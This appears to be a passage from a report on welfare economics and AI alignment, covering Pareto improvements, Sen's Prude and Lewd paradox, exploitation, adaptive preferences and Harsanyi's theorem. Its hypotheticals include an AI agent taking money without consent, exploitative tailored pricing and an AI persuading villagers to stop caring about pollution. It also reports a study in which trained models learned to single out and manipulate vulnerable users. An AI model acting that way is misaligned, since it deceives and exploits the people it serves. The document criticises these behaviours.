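Even if Nozick is right that the tax is unjust, the medicine still keeps Cleo alive. The difference between whether a transfer is just and whether it does good matters for an AI agent that can use Ana's bank account. If the agent sent Cleo £1 a day without asking Ana, many supporters of progressive taxation would object, because Ana can vote on her taxes and appeal against them but has no such control over the agent. A designer can forbid an AI to take anyone's money and still let it tell a legislator that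 a proposed tax would do more good than harm.

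## Can an action benefit everyone and still be wrong?

A tax that pays for Cleo's medicine fails the Pareto test but may still do good. Some actions may also pass the test and still be wrong. If so, an AI that relies on the test will do some things it shouldn't, as well as miss chances to help.

### Prude, Lewd and one book

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, imagined two people, Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Prude wants nobody to read it, but if somebody must, he would rather suffer through it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but the thought of Prude reading it would please him even more.

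| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | nobody reads |

Suppose each man has the final say over his own reading. Lewd would rather read the book than have nobody read it, so "Lewd reads" is better than "nobody reads". Prude would rather have nobody read it than read it himself, so "nobody reads" is better than "Prude reads". But both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by the Pareto principle "Prude reads" is better. Whichever option we pick, another one is better.

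The problem also arises in other cases. Sen proved that no method of ranking social options can work for every set of preferences, obey the Pareto principle, and also give at least two people the final say over at least one pair of options each. Suppose Ana has the final say over *x* and *y*, and Ben over *z* and *w*. Ana ranks the options *w*, *x*, *y*, *z* from best to worst, and Ben ranks them *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*. Then *x* must rank above *y* because Ana decides that pair, *y* above *z* because both prefer it, *z* above *w* because Ben decides that pair, and *w* above *x* because both prefer it, which makes the ranking circular.

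Sen concluded that the Pareto principle is not acceptable as a universal rule. If Lewd is reading the book, an AI looking for win-win changes will count taking it from him and making Prude read it as one.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard replied that people can waive their rights. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promises not to, and both would be happy with the deal. Sen answered that nobody could easily check whether Prude was really reading. He also objected that Gibbard's solution always sacrifices what people want for their own lives to what they want for other people's. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, defends Gibbard on both points, arguing that a deal that is hard to enforce can still be a good one, and that Prude himself cares more about Lewd's reading than about his own.

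Sen added that Lewd might refuse the deal because he thinks people should mind their own business. Chang argues that Lewd then doesn't prefer the deal all things considered, so the Pareto principle doesn't favour it. But Chang's argument assumes that welfare means satisfied preferences. If welfare means happiness, the deal might make both men happier even though Lewd turned it down, and an AI that correctly predicted this could impose the deal on them as a Pareto improvement. Gibbard's reply wouldn't justify that, because it only justifies offering people a trade.

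Robert Nozick denied that rights rank outcomes. In his view, Lewd's right to read the book makes the decision his, without implying that the world is better if he reads it. Any ranking of outcomes applies only to what people's own decisions leave open. Prude leaves the book alone, Lewd picks it up, and there is no circle in the ranking because Lewd's right doesn't place "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads". There is still another outcome that both men prefer, so Nozick's solution gives rights priority over the Pareto principle.

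Others would ignore meddlesome preferences, much as a designer might ignore hostile ones. If we count only each man's preferences about his own reading, "Lewd reads" becomes better for *both* of them than "Prude reads", which reverses the Pareto verdict. Chang proposes a compromise that counts meddlesome preferences when everyone agrees on an outcome, but may set them aside when people disagree. An intolerant majority then couldn't justify driving out a minority by citing its dislike of them.

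Sen noted that the conflict disappears if at least one person always sides with other people's rights and wants that preference to count, because the illiberal outcome then lacks unanimous support. Among billions of people, somebody would probably object to making Prude read, so the conflict is more likely when an AI's test covers only a household or the two sides of a deal. The conflict may be hard to remove altogether, because the website Mapping Ignorance reports a proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that it can arise even when people are free to describe the same events differently.

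### Rescue at a price

Unlike Prude and Lewd, people don't always bargain as equals. Suppose Ana's car has broken down in the desert, and Ben is the only driver who will pass before her water runs out. Giving her a lift would cost him £50. She would pay up to £100,000, which is everything she has. Any price in between leaves both of them better off than if he drove on. At £200, Ana gains £99,800 and Ben gains £150. At £99,000, Ana gains £1,000 and Ben gains £98,950. Both deals pass the Pareto test, which can't rank one above the other.

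Exploiting someone means taking unfair advantage of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) distinguishes harmful exploitation, which leaves the victim worse off, from mutually beneficial exploitation, and reports that most philosophers consider the mutually beneficial kind exploitative because it is in some way unfair. Judging whether a deal is unfair requires a standard of fairness. John Locke thought a just price was the market price at the place of sale. On his view, a merchant could charge more for corn in a port close to famine than in a well-supplied one, partly because merchants who can't profit in good markets can't cover their losses in bad ones. But charging the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually sells for £100 would be unjust.

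The philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposed a similar standard in his 1996 book *Exploitation*. Under his standard, a price is fair if it matches what informed buyers and sellers would agree on in a competitive market, where nobody can take special advantage of anyone else's predicament. If many drivers were passing, Ana could get a lift for little more than £50.

Wertheimer also discussed a puzzle about such deals. If Ben is free to refuse a deal with Ana, and they would both consent to it and benefit from it, it seems that making the deal can't be worse than refusing it. The puzzle is easy to answer in the desert case, because Ben isn't free to drive on when he can save a life for £50. Charging Ana £99,000 is better than leaving her to die, but it is still wrong because he could have saved her for £200.

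The puzzle is harder when nobody has a duty to help. Suppose a company could build a factory in a poor country, where it would pay workers twice what they can earn elsewhere but much less than a fair wage. These four claims all look plausible:

- The company has no duty to build the factory.
- Paying the unfair wage is wrong.
- Building the factory and paying the unfair wage is better than not building it, since everyone affected gains and the workers consent.
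- A permissible act is always better than a wrong one.

These claims can't all be true. The first two imply that staying away is permissible and paying the unfair wage is wrong. The fourth then implies that staying away is better, which contradicts the third. The fourth claim seems the easiest to give up. A company may owe the workers nothing if it stays away, but if it hires them, it owes them more than the unfair wage, even though that wage leaves them better off than if it had stayed away. So a deal can be better than no deal, as the Pareto principle implies, and still be wrong.

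Rules that prevent exploitation can also fail the Pareto test. Suppose a law capped the price of a lift at £200 and Ben would still stop. Compared with having no law, Ana would be £98,800 better off and Ben £98,800 worse off, so the cap fails the test.

An AI seller could do to thousands of people what Ben does to Ana. Suppose boilers break down on a freezing night and only one repair company can reach them. The company normally charges £150 for a repair that costs it £80. Its AI agent uses customers' messages and payment records to work out the most each would pay, then quotes each of them £10 below that amount.

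| Customer | Most they would pay | Gain at £150 | Gain at the tailored price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | £200 | £50 | £10 |
| Ben | £1,000 | £850 | £10 |
| Cleo, who has a newborn baby | £6,000 | £5,850 | £10 |

The company's profit rises from £210 to £6,930. All three customers are still better off than with no repair, so telling the agent to make only deals that benefit both sides doesn't stop it from charging these prices. Locke's standard would let the agent charge everyone more if the cold weather made engineers scarce, but not charge Cleo more because she has a baby. Tailored prices do help customers who can't afford £150. The agent would offer a repair for £110 to someone who can pay only £120. The company could keep this advantage by tailoring its prices only downwards.

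### Learning to want less

Cleo knows that she is paying too much, but other people accept bad terms because they no longer want anything better. The social theorist Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If welfare means satisfied preferences, a fox who has stopped wanting grapes loses nothing by not having any. Elster raised this as an objection to utilitarianism, but it applies equally to a Pareto test that relies on preferences. His objection doesn't cover people who deliberately train themselves to want less, as the Stoics advised, because they control the change, whereas the fox's preferences adapt without his choosing it.

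Sen argued that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time often learn to expect little. His *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Widows were a particularly deprived group, yet only 2.5% of them said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 48.5% of widowers. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes severely malnourished women in an Indian village without reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to see it differently.

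Such reports don't prove that people's wants have changed. Some of the widows may have wanted better health but seen no point in complaining. Sen and Nussbaum would look instead at what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can get enough to eat. An outsider who does this may override what people sincerely want, but one who relies only on how satisfied they say they are may conclude that the widows needed no doctor.

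An AI could deliberately make people want less. In the river example, banning the factory from dumping waste fails the Pareto test because the factory loses 10. Suppose an AI instead shows the villagers a stream of persuasive material until they no longer care about swimming, fishing or the smell, and their loss from the pollution falls from 15 to 1. If welfare means satisfied preferences, the villagers have gained 14 and the factory has lost nothing, so the persuasion passes the Pareto test.

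The gain appears only because the persuasion changes the preferences used to value the river. The dirty river is worth −15 by the villagers' original preferences and −1 by their new ones, and the persuasion changes neither value. A designer could rule out the persuasion by requiring a change to be an improvement by both sets of preferences. But this would also rule out curing a gambler who doesn't yet want to stop, even if he would be grateful afterwards. Someone has to decide which ways of changing people's wants are legitimate. If welfare includes health, the persuasion is less effective at raising measured welfare, because the water still makes the villagers ill.

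*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises the common practice of treating a person's preferences as fixed. People construct their preferences from their values and their reasons for acting, and it is unclear what aligning an AI with someone's preferences means once those preferences change or conflict across contexts. The paper proposes instead aligning an AI with standards suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, negotiated by the people affected. A good assistant presumably wouldn't talk clients out of their ambitions to make them easier to please. But the villagers would need to negotiate those standards before an AI had changed what they wanted.

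*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) examines eight ways of defining alignment for people whose preferences can change. Each definition either allows undesirable influence or makes the AI too averse to risk. Training can also reward manipulation without anyone intending it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else.

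### People who would not otherwise exist

Persuasion changes what the villagers want, but other choices change which people will exist. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit described a 14-year-old girl who chooses to have a child and, because she is so young, gives the child a bad start in life. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start. As long as her child's life is worth living, her choice hasn't made that child worse off, because the child would never have existed if she had waited. Many people think she should have waited, but it is hard to say whom she has wronged. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

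It also affects policies that last for generations. Suppose a society can conserve its natural resources or use them up. Like the drive to the supermarket, the choice changes who is conceived, and after 200 years the population consists of entirely different people than it would have under the other policy. A life with welfare above 0 is worth living.

| Policy | Each person alive now | Each of the million people alive in 200 years |
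|---|---|---|
| Conserve resources | 5 | 8 |
| Use them up | 6 | 3 |

Using up the resources leaves everyone alive now better off than conservation would. It makes no future person worse off, because the people who would live at a welfare level of 3 would never have existed under conservation. If the test compares only how the same person fares under each policy, using up the resources is a Pareto improvement. Switching back to conservation fails the test, because everyone alive now would lose a point of welfare.

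A designer could count not existing as a welfare of 0. Using up the society's resources then fails, because the million people who would have lived at 8 lose 8 each. But conservation still fails too, and every decision not to have a happy child would count as making that child worse off. Parfit suggested instead that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. This favours conservation, but it requires an interpersonal comparison between the people at 3 and the people at 8.

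Even ordinary AI systems can make decisions of this kind. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, points out that a system for allocating doctors' time and medical tests makes trade-offs that affect patients' lifespans and fertility. He warns that an AI that learns its goals by pooling existing people's preferences may already be committed to judging actions by how they affect particular people. People alive now might care enough about later generations to prefer conservation, but the value of conservation would then depend on their sympathy, as Cleo's share of Ana's income did in Hochman and Rodgers's argument.

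Choices that change how many people exist are harder still. Eckersley describes proofs by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy a few plausible requirements at once. One requirement is that a population of lives barely worth living, however large, shouldn't count as better than a smaller population of very happy people. Eckersley suggests that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should leave some comparisons uncertain, and perhaps ask humans for guidance. But he proves that leaving just one of the conflicting requirements uncertain isn't enough to avoid a circle like the one in Sen's example.

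### The case against overriding unanimity

A designer might respond to these cases by giving fairness some weight alongside welfare. Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, argue that this sometimes means choosing an outcome that is worse for everyone.

Their proof concerns rules that give each possible situation a score. If the score depends on anything besides people's welfare, there must be two situations, *x* and *y*, in which each person's welfare is the same but *x* scores higher. For example, punishments might fit the crime in *x* but not in *y*. If everyone in *y* then gets a little more of something they all want, such as money, they are all better off than in *x*. But if the score has no sudden jumps as the amount of money changes, a small enough addition still leaves *x* with the higher score.

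For example, suppose ten people each have a welfare of 10, and the rule's score is total welfare plus 5 points if punishments fit the crime. Then *x* scores 105 and *y* scores 100. If extra money raises each person's welfare in *y* by 0.1, *y*'s score rises to 101, and the rule still chooses *x*.

The usual reply is that fairness matters when people's interests conflict, and they don't conflict when everyone prefers the same outcome. *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (Chang, 2000) describes a rule that ranks situations by welfare and uses fairness only to break ties. If *x* and *y* both have a total welfare of 100 and *x* is fairer, the rule ranks *x* higher, but if everyone in *y* then gets slightly more money, it ranks *y* higher. The rule gives fairness some weight and never chooses an outcome that is worse for everyone. The proof doesn't apply to it because its ranking changes suddenly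 instead of smoothly.

Kaplow and Shavell object that, under a theory like Chang's, the tiniest saving in administrative costs can outweigh any amount of unfairness. They also object that fairness doesn't matter if a reform makes everyone richer, but does if the reform leaves one person a penny poorer. Chang replies that the saving outweighs unfairness only when everyone would rather have the saving, and that the person who loses a penny has a complaint nobody has when everyone gains, since others are gaining at that person's expense.

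Chang also questions the assumption that the ranking of two options can't depend on which other options are available. To stop Lewd from reading the book, Prude may waive his own right not to read it, but he has no reason to do so if Lewd can't read it anyway. Chang would therefore rank "Prude reads" above "nobody reads" only when "Lewd reads" is a real possibility. Kaplow and Shavell consider this sort of dependence absurd.

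In a 2003 comment, Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Chang added that the proof applies within a single society, where people's preferences are given. Without further assumptions, it doesn't rule out using different welfare-based rules in different societies for reasons other than welfare. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agreed, but replied that this doesn't help the views they were criticising, because someone who thinks punishment should fit the crime wants this principle to influence decisions *within* a society.

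None of this supports a Pareto-only definition. Kaplow and Shavell want policies to depend only on people's welfare, but they allow one person's gain to outweigh another's loss. Their proof does show that a rule against unfair deals can leave both sides worse off. Suppose the repair company's agent may never charge more than £150, but reaching a remote farmhouse costs £160. The farmer would gladly pay £400, but the limit prevents the deal.

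The designer could let customers waive the limit. The farmer would, but so would Cleo if the agent told her that the choice was £5,990 or no repair. Chang's approach can separate the two cases by asking whether the company could do the repair for £150 without losing money. It would lose money at the farmhouse, where both sides prefer the higher price to no repair. Cleo's repair costs only £80, so the company could do it for £150. She would rather pay that and the company would rather charge £5,990, so their interests conflict and the price can be decided on fairness. To apply this rule, somebody has to know what each repair costs, and the company has a reason to exaggerate.

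## What does Harsanyi's theorem add to the Pareto principle?

The Pareto principle alone ranks few options, because most choices leave somebody worse off. In 1955, John Harsanyi proved that the principle has much stronger implications when combined with the standard theory of choice under risk.

In expected utility theory, the value of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The utilities come from people's attitudes to gambles. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) illustrates this with fruit. Suppose Ana likes bananas most and coconuts least, so we set her utility for a banana at 1 and for a coconut at 0. If she is indifferent between a strawberry for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut, her utility for a strawberry is 0.6.

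The theory applies to any ranking of gambles that meets four conditions:

- *Completeness.* Of any two gambles, one is at least as good as the other.
- *Transitivity.* If one gamble is at least as good as a second, and the second as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- *Continuity.* No outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.
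- *Independence.* If one gamble is better than another, it stays better when we mix the same chance of some third gamble into both.

### Three options and a lottery

Suppose Ana and Ben have these utilities for three options and for a lottery with a 28% chance of A and a 72% chance of B.

| Option | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| Lottery between A and B | 2.8 | 2.88 |

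The Pareto principle doesn't rank A, B and C against one another. But Ana and Ben both prefer C to the lottery, so if we apply the principle to expectations, it ranks C above the lottery. Suppose a social ranking puts both A and B above C. By independence, it must also put the lottery above C, since the lottery is certain to produce either A or B, and this contradicts the Pareto principle.

There are six ways to rank A, B and C without ties, and this argument rules out the two that put C last. Each of the other four corresponds to a weighted sum. If Ana's utility has weight *w* and Ben's has weight 1 − *w*, A scores 10*w*, B scores 4(1 − *w*) and C scores 3. B comes first if *w* is below 0.25, A comes first if it is above 0.3, and C comes first in between.

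### The theorem and its proof

Harsanyi's theorem generalises this result. It assumes that each person's ranking of gambles obeys expected utility theory, that the social ranking does too, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. It concludes that social utility *W* is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

*W*(*x*) = *a*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *a*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*) + a constant.

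The third assumption, Pareto indifference, allows negative weights. A malicious planner who scores every option by −*u*₁ − *u*₂ satisfies it, because the planner is indifferent whenever Ana and Ben both are. To make all the weights positive, we need the strong Pareto principle, which adds that a gamble is better if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else.

Another version requires only that society prefer whatever everyone strictly prefers. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) notes, citing the economist John Weymark, that this isn't enough to guarantee a weighted sum. If Ana and Ben have exactly opposite preferences, no option is better for both, so the requirement never applies.

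Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof for two people needs little algebra. Let each person's worst outcome have a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. Let *W*(*a*, *b*) be the social utility when Ana gets *a* and Ben gets *b*, with *W*(0, 0) = 0. The proof compares two tosses of a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | Ana gets *a*, Ben gets *b* | both get 0 |
| Second toss | Ana gets *a*, Ben gets 0 | Ana gets 0, Ben gets *b* |

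In both tosses, Ana has an even chance of *a* and Ben has an even chance of *b*. Each is indifferent between the tosses, so society must be too. Therefore ½*W*(*a*, *b*) = ½*W*(*a*, 0) + ½*W*(0, *b*), and so *W*(*a*, *b*) = *W*(*a*, 0) + *W*(0, *b*).

Ana is also indifferent between getting *a* for certain and a gamble that gives her 1 with probability *a* and otherwise 0. If Ben gets 0 either way, society must again be indifferent, so *W*(*a*, 0) = *a* × *W*(1, 0). The same reasoning for Ben gives *W*(0, *b*) = *b* × *W*(0, 1). Social utility is therefore *a* × *W*(1, 0) + *b* × *W*(0, 1), where the constants *W*(1, 0) and *W*(0, 1) are the weights.

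Harsanyi's original proof relied on an unstated assumption that any outcome for Ana can occur together with any outcome for Ben, as these coin tosses require. Later authors proved the theorem without this assumption, though the weights are then not always unique.

An egalitarian may object to treating the two tosses as equally good. If *a* and *b* are both 1, the first toss always leaves Ana and Ben equal and the second never does. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts that someone who values equality for its own sake has a principled reason to reject the Pareto principle for gambles. An egalitarian who strictly prefers the first toss should still prefer it if its chance of success were very slightly lower, even though Ana and Ben would then both prefer the second. People also reject this form of the Pareto principle if they oppose the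 ambulance that kills one pedestrian to save five patients, even though it lowers every resident's risk of death.

### What it costs to leave options unranked

Anyone who accepts the Pareto principle for gambles and wants complete, consistent choices under risk must weigh people's interests against each other. A Pareto-only definition avoids this by giving up completeness. But an AI with no ranking of A and C still has to do something when it must choose between them, even if it only leaves things as they are.

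Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions that affect Ana and Ben, and their utilities add up over time. The status quo is A in 280 cases and B in the other 720, and the AI can always switch to C. Switching from A to C lowers Ana's utility by 7, and switching from B to C lowers Ben's by 1. If the AI may make only Pareto improvements on the status quo, it never switches.

| Policy | Ana's total | Ben's total |
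|---|---|---|
| Never switch | 2,800 | 2,880 |
| Always switch to C | 3,000 | 3,000 |

The AI refuses every change that would make either person worse off, which leaves both worse off than if it had made all of those changes.

A defender of the Pareto test could apply it to whole policies instead of single decisions. The AI may then always switch, even though each switch still hurts somebody. But the test doesn't determine which policy to choose when some favour Ana and others favour Ben. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proves that if an AI acts for two parties and can choose between policies at random, every Pareto-efficient policy maximises some weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities. So an AI that never misses an opportunity to help both parties acts as though it had given each a weight, even if nobody chose the weights.

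An AI could also use a range of weights and rank one option above another only when its weighted total is higher under every set of weights in the range. In the report's first example, policy A left Ana, Ben and Cleo at 5 each, B at (6, 6, 5), C at (13, 5, 0) and D at (4, 15, 15). If nobody's welfare may count more than twice as much as anybody else's, D ranks above the other three policies and B still ranks above A, while C remains unranked against A and B. Four of the six pairs are therefore ranked, compared with one under the Pareto criterion.

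This approach also gives up completeness, but only where people who accept that range of weights could reasonably disagree. It can still cause the problem in the 1,000 decisions if the range is wide enough to leave C unranked against both A and B. The AI can avoid that by picking one set of weights from the range and using it for every decision.

### Choosing the weights

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. In the example with Ana and Ben, A is best if each has half the weight, and B is best if Ana has only a fifth. Even "half each" has no clear meaning yet, because the units of utility are arbitrary. Multiplying Ana's numbers by 100 doesn't change her choices between gambles, but it gives her utility 100 times as much influence on the sum. Greaves accepts that for this reason Harsanyi established at most a *weighted* form of utilitarianism.

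Gustafsson and Kowalczyk then derive equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. To apply this principle, we have to know when Ana and Ben are equally well off, which is one of the comparisons Robbins thought we couldn't settle by observation.

Harsanyi offered another argument in 1953, based on an imagined observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in society, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. A rational observer would choose whatever gives the highest average utility. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, discuss several difficulties with this argument, including that observers with different attitudes to risk would arrive at different sums, and that it is hard to imagine having someone else's preferences while remaining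 the person who makes the judgment.

A third approach scores each person's options from 0 for their worst to 1 for their best, then adds up the scores. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, derive this rule by adding further conditions to Harsanyi's, including that the social ranking must not depend on which person has which preferences. In the example, A gives Ana 1 and Ben 0, B gives Ana 0 and Ben 1, and C gives Ana 0.3 and Ben 0.75. C wins with a total of 1.05.

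The result depends on which options set the ends of the scale. Suppose we add an option that would leave Ana at −10 and Ben at 0, which neither of them would choose. Ana's range is now 20 instead of 10, so her scores for A, B and C become 1, 0.5 and 0.65. Ben's are still 0, 1 and 0.75. B now wins with 1.5, against 1.4 for C and 1 for A.

Peitler and Schlag offer two versions of the rule. One sets the scale by the options now available, and the other by everything that could happen in the setting. The two versions favor different options in a case they take from the economist David Pearce. Four children would each get 1,001 toys under one option and 1,000 under another. A fifth child has a fatal illness, which only the second option would cure. If these two options set the scale, one extra toy counts as much as the fifth child's life, and the rule favors the extra toys by 4 to 1. If the scale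 also includes possible situations in which each of the other children dies, an extra toy counts for almost nothing, and the rule favors the option with the cure.

The choice of weights can also change which policy is favoured in ordinary economic cases. In another of Peitler and Schlag's examples, a monopolist charges students $20 and adults $35, but would charge everyone $30 if the law required a single price. A single price lowers the students' surplus from $10,000 to $2,500 and raises the adults' from $61,250 to $80,000, so the total in dollars is higher. But if each group's surplus is divided by what it would be if the product were free, the students' score falls from 0.25 to 0.06 and the adults' rises from 0.25 to 0.33. With equal numbers of students and adults, the total score is then higher under separate prices.

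### Whether the sum measures welfare

Harsanyi thought his theorem provided a foundation for utilitarianism. Sen and Weymark disagreed because the utilities in the theorem represent people's rankings of gambles and need not be proportional to welfare.

Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their welfare. If Ana and Ben both have a welfare of 5, their utilities add up to 4.47, but if Ana has 10 and Ben has 0, they add up to 3.16. Total welfare is 10 in both cases, yet the theorem's sum is higher when welfare is equal. This is the square-root version of prioritarianism, which gives more weight to people who are worse off. So, as Sen said, the theorem doesn't by itself establish utilitarianism.

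But the theorem does constrain prioritarians. Suppose one option is better for a person than another whenever it gives that person higher expected welfare. One option gives Ana and Ben a welfare of 4.5 each for certain. The other gives both of them 10 or both of them 0, depending on a fair coin toss, so each has an expected welfare of 5. The coin toss is better for both. But a prioritarian who adds up the square roots of people's welfare gives it an expected score of 3.16, against 4.24 for the certain option, and so chooses the option that is worse for both. The prioritarian must either say that avoiding risk is also better for each individual or reject the Pareto principle for gambles.

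Harsanyi never accepted Sen's criticism. He thought that if we use people's utilities to choose policies, refusing to call them welfare is an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation."

Greaves defends him on different grounds, arguing that before decision theory, words like "well-being" didn't refer to one precise quantity. Similarly, someone who can tell which of two boxes is bigger may have no definite meaning in mind for "twice the size", which could refer to length or volume. Suppose Cleo thinks that two years with an illness are as good as one healthy year, but she would accept no more than a 20% risk of death to be cured. Measured by time, life with the illness is worth half as much as healthy life, but measured by gambles it is worth 80% as much. If neither measure was what people had originally meant by welfare, Harsanyi was free to choose the one based on gambles.

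The dispute over what the utility numbers mean matters less for a Pareto-only definition. Even if Sen and Weymark are right, a complete ranking that satisfies Harsanyi's assumptions still has to trade one person's interests against another's.

### The fairness of a coin toss

Suppose Ana and Ben need the same medicine equally badly, and there is only one dose. Each has a utility of 1 with it and 0 without it. If their weights are equal, giving the dose to either of them scores 1. Tossing a coin to decide also scores 1, because ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. So under Harsanyi's theorem, a coin toss is no better than giving the medicine to Ana.

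The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is better because it gives Ben a fair chance. Many people agree with him. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, mention an 1841 case in which a seaman named Holmes helped throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a ship sank. The judge at his trial said the victims should have been chosen by lot. Lotteries also leave less room for prejudice and corruption.

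Harsanyi replied that people's genes and life histories are already random. He saw no reason why a lottery run by officials should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature." Another objection is that if fairness requires a coin toss, the tossing would never end. After Ana wins, the choice is again between giving the medicine to her and giving it to Ben, so fairness should require another toss.

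Epstein and Segal answer that Ana and Ben no longer have equal claims after the toss, because Ben has had his fair chance. They drop independence but keep a weaker condition that follows from it: if two options are equally good, a lottery with a 30% chance of one and a 70% chance of the other is as good as a lottery with those chances reversed. They then add a condition that contradicts independence, which is that tossing a fair coin between two equally good options is better than either option if people disagree about which they prefer. They prove that the social ranking must then follow a certain kind of quadratic formula. A simple example is the product of two people's expected utilities. Giving the medicine to Ana scores 1 × 0 = 0, while tossing the coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. (Dalrymple's proposal for choosing among win-win plans also maximises a product, so it can favour lotteries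 in the same way.)

A ranking like this works only if society remembers past lotteries. In Epstein and Segal's example, two people share one cure, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two payments. One payment is worth 2 to a person and both are worth 3. The best plan is to toss a coin for the cure and give each person one payment. The winner gets 12 and the loser 2, so each expects 7. If officials recalculate after the toss, they will give both payments to the loser, because that raises the product of the two people's totals from 12 × 2 to 10 × 3. But if they always do this, each person expects only 6.5 before the toss, so officials should keep to the original plan.

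This answers the objection about endless coin tosses, but it makes the theory more complicated, because the best action now depends on what might have happened earlier. A supporter of Harsanyi could instead count being treated fairly as part of each person's welfare, so winning a toss would be a different outcome from receiving the medicine through favouritism. Neither solution supports a Pareto-only definition. Epstein and Segal's formula still weighs gains against losses, and the Pareto test doesn't determine whether tossing the coin is better than giving the medicine to Ana.

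### How AI researchers use the theorem

In *Human Compatible*, Russell uses Harsanyi's theorem to explain how a machine should act on behalf of many people. An earlier post on the forum LessWrong, *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, applies the theorem to "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew and understood more. The post warns that an AI that doesn't maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities may make a choice that everyone would reject. Its version of the Pareto principle applies only when everyone strictly prefers one option, and it also assumes that such a case exists.

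A commenter on the post asked what would happen if the AI also had to leave nobody worse off in expectation than they would be without it. Suppose one person wants at least 90% of the universe made into paperclips, another wants at least 90% made into staples, and neither cares about anything else. Without the AI they would fight, and each would have a 30% chance of winning. If the AI picks one outcome outright, the other person's chance falls from 30% to zero. Choosing by coin toss raises both chances to 50%, but an AI that follows expected utility theory can't prefer the toss to both of its possible results.

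So if "no AI" is the baseline, a rule against making anyone worse off can conflict with expected utility theory even when a Pareto improvement is available. Another commenter suggested tossing a coin to decide which of two ordinary expected-utility AIs to build. Both people would accept this, but neither AI's utility function would assign any value to the toss.

More recent work often cites the theorem to justify adding up scores. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* treats measures of an algorithm's fairness and accuracy as the individuals in the theorem, and concludes that the algorithm's overall value must be a weighted sum of these measures. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* uses the theorem to justify considering only weighted sums of people's utilities, but leaves the choice of weights to others.

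Some of Harsanyi's assumptions are easy to satisfy in AI. A developer can design a system to maximise an expected score, so that the social ranking obeys expected utility theory. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) finds that if a decision-maker violates the Pareto principle only slightly, the result is still close to a weighted sum.

The assumptions about individuals are more doubtful. People don't always follow expected utility theory, and they may have no settled view about some options. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) describes how economists have extended the theory to people with incomplete rankings by giving each person several utility functions instead of one.

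Even people who follow the theory may not reveal the utilities that the theorem needs. AI developers usually ask people which of two responses they prefer, without offering them gambles. *Algorithmic Impact* uses a standard model that infers the strength of a preference from how consistently somebody chooses. If Ana picks the response she prefers 95% of the time, the inferred difference in utility is ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. If Ben picks his 60% of the time, the difference is ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.41. With equal weights, Ana's preference counts about seven times as much as Ben's. That might be right if Ben cares less about the answer, but he might have chosen less consistently because he was tired.

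Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Critch shows that an AI acting for people with different beliefs generally can't reach a Pareto-efficient result by maximising a fixed weighted sum. The LessWrong post also assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences. Its author acknowledged this after a commenter pointed out that, without this assumption, people or the AI might gain by creating, destroying or modifying people.

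Finally, the theorem doesn't determine whose utilities belong in the sum. If a developer applies the Pareto principle only to an AI's users, the theorem produces a weighted sum of the users' utilities, and a third party such as Cleo counts only if some user cares about her.

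## What if people disagree about the facts?

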